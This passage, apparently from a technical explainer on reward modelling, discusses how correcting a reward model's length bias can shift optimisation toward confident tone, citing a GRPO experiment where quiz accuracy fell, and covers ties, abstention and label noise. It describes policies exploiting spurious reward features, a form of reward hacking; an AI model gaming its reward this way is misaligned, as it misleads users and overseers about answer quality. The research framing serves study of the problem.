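Subtracting the length trend overcorrected, so the model tended to prefer plainer answers. Fixing neurons avoided this but barely changed the bias on this benchmark.

### When another bias takes over

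Successfully correcting one bias can make another worse. Suppose a reward model's scores depend on length with a weight of 0.8 and on confident tone with a weight of 0.6, where length and tone are unrelated and measured in standard deviations. Best-of-16 then raises length by 0.8 × 1.77 = 1.42 standard deviations and confidence by 1.06. If we remove length from the scores, selection depends only on tone, so confidence rises by 1.77. A policy trained with GRPO would shift similarly, because GRPO also ignores the scale of the scores. But under a plain KL penalty with the same β, confidence would rise no more than before.

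*Reward Bias Substitution* reports an apparent example. It describes training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a Skywork reward model, using length penalties of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and four seeds per penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, an open-ended quiz | 56% | 41% |

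Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. Without the length penalty, confidence and quiz accuracy stayed at the starting policy's level, so the penalty caused the damage. It is less clear that optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence. Hedges take up words, so a length penalty discourages them directly, and short answers may also leave out reasoning the model needs. The experiment used only one policy and one reward model. Training the same policy with the length penalty alone would help separate these explanations.

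The paper also reanalysed the method of subtracting the average score at each length. On AlpacaEval, the subtraction reduced the average correlation between score and length across all responses from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, however, all four newer reward models ended up favouring shorter answers, and three had a stronger length preference than before. This agrees with the overcorrection on RM-Bench.

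These failures are hard to detect on a benchmark. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response. In the proof, the test data, reward model and correction stay the same, but the correction helps some starting policies and harms others because they write different responses. The paper therefore recommends using best-of-n or a short policy training run with at least two starting policies, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy each time. None of the 30 published works it surveyed included enough measurements to rule out substitution. The paper's own method tracks only average changes in features chosen beforehand, so a bias could still move to an unmeasured feature.

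### Ties, abstention and better pairs

If annotators can't choose between two responses, developers can record a tie instead of forcing a choice. A tie pulls the margin between the two rewards toward zero without the noise that a coin-toss label adds. Dropping the pair also avoids that noise, but it leaves any existing default in place, whereas a tie reduces it. When annotators judge a long and a short answer equally good, the tie is direct evidence that the extra length had no value, but a tie is misleading if they didn't read the answers.

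Abstaining is also possible when scoring responses. Developers can train several reward models and ignore score margins smaller than the disagreement between them. The models should preferably come from different pretraining runs, because they then share fewer errors.

The choice of response pairs determines what a reward model can learn from their labels. Zhao notes that labels become noisy and expensive when the two responses are too similar. To separate quality from length, developers need pairs that differ clearly in quality, with the better response longer in half of them and shorter in the rest.

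At a given budget, labeling new pairs is usually more informative than relabeling old ones. With a 30% flip rate, the majority of three labels is wrong 21.6% of the time. By the earlier sample-size formula, a pair labeled this way is worth 0.32 of a clean one, while three new pairs with one label each are worth 0.48 in total. If every label is random, taking the majority doesn't help. Repeated labels are still useful for finding contested pairs, which may deserve the most care. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the resulting model's preferences differed from the clean model's on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% after reversing the 30% with the largest margins.

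Developers can also train reward models on both which response won and how strong the preference was, as *ResponseRank* (2025) does. In its simulated control tasks, this improved the trained policies but hardly changed the reward models' accuracy. *ABC-Align* (2026) combines human labels on as little as 1% of the data with cheap labels from a teacher model. One real teacher it tested disagreed with people mainly about style, and a correction that assumes every label is equally likely to be flipped would not fix that error.

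New comparisons, strength labels and genuine ties add information about what people prefer. Noise correction adds only an estimate of the flip rate. Probes, neuron edits and length penalties add only a developer's decision that a certain feature shouldn't count. If a reward model was trained on coin-toss labels, removing its preference for length would therefore leave it ranking responses by some other, equally arbitrary feature.
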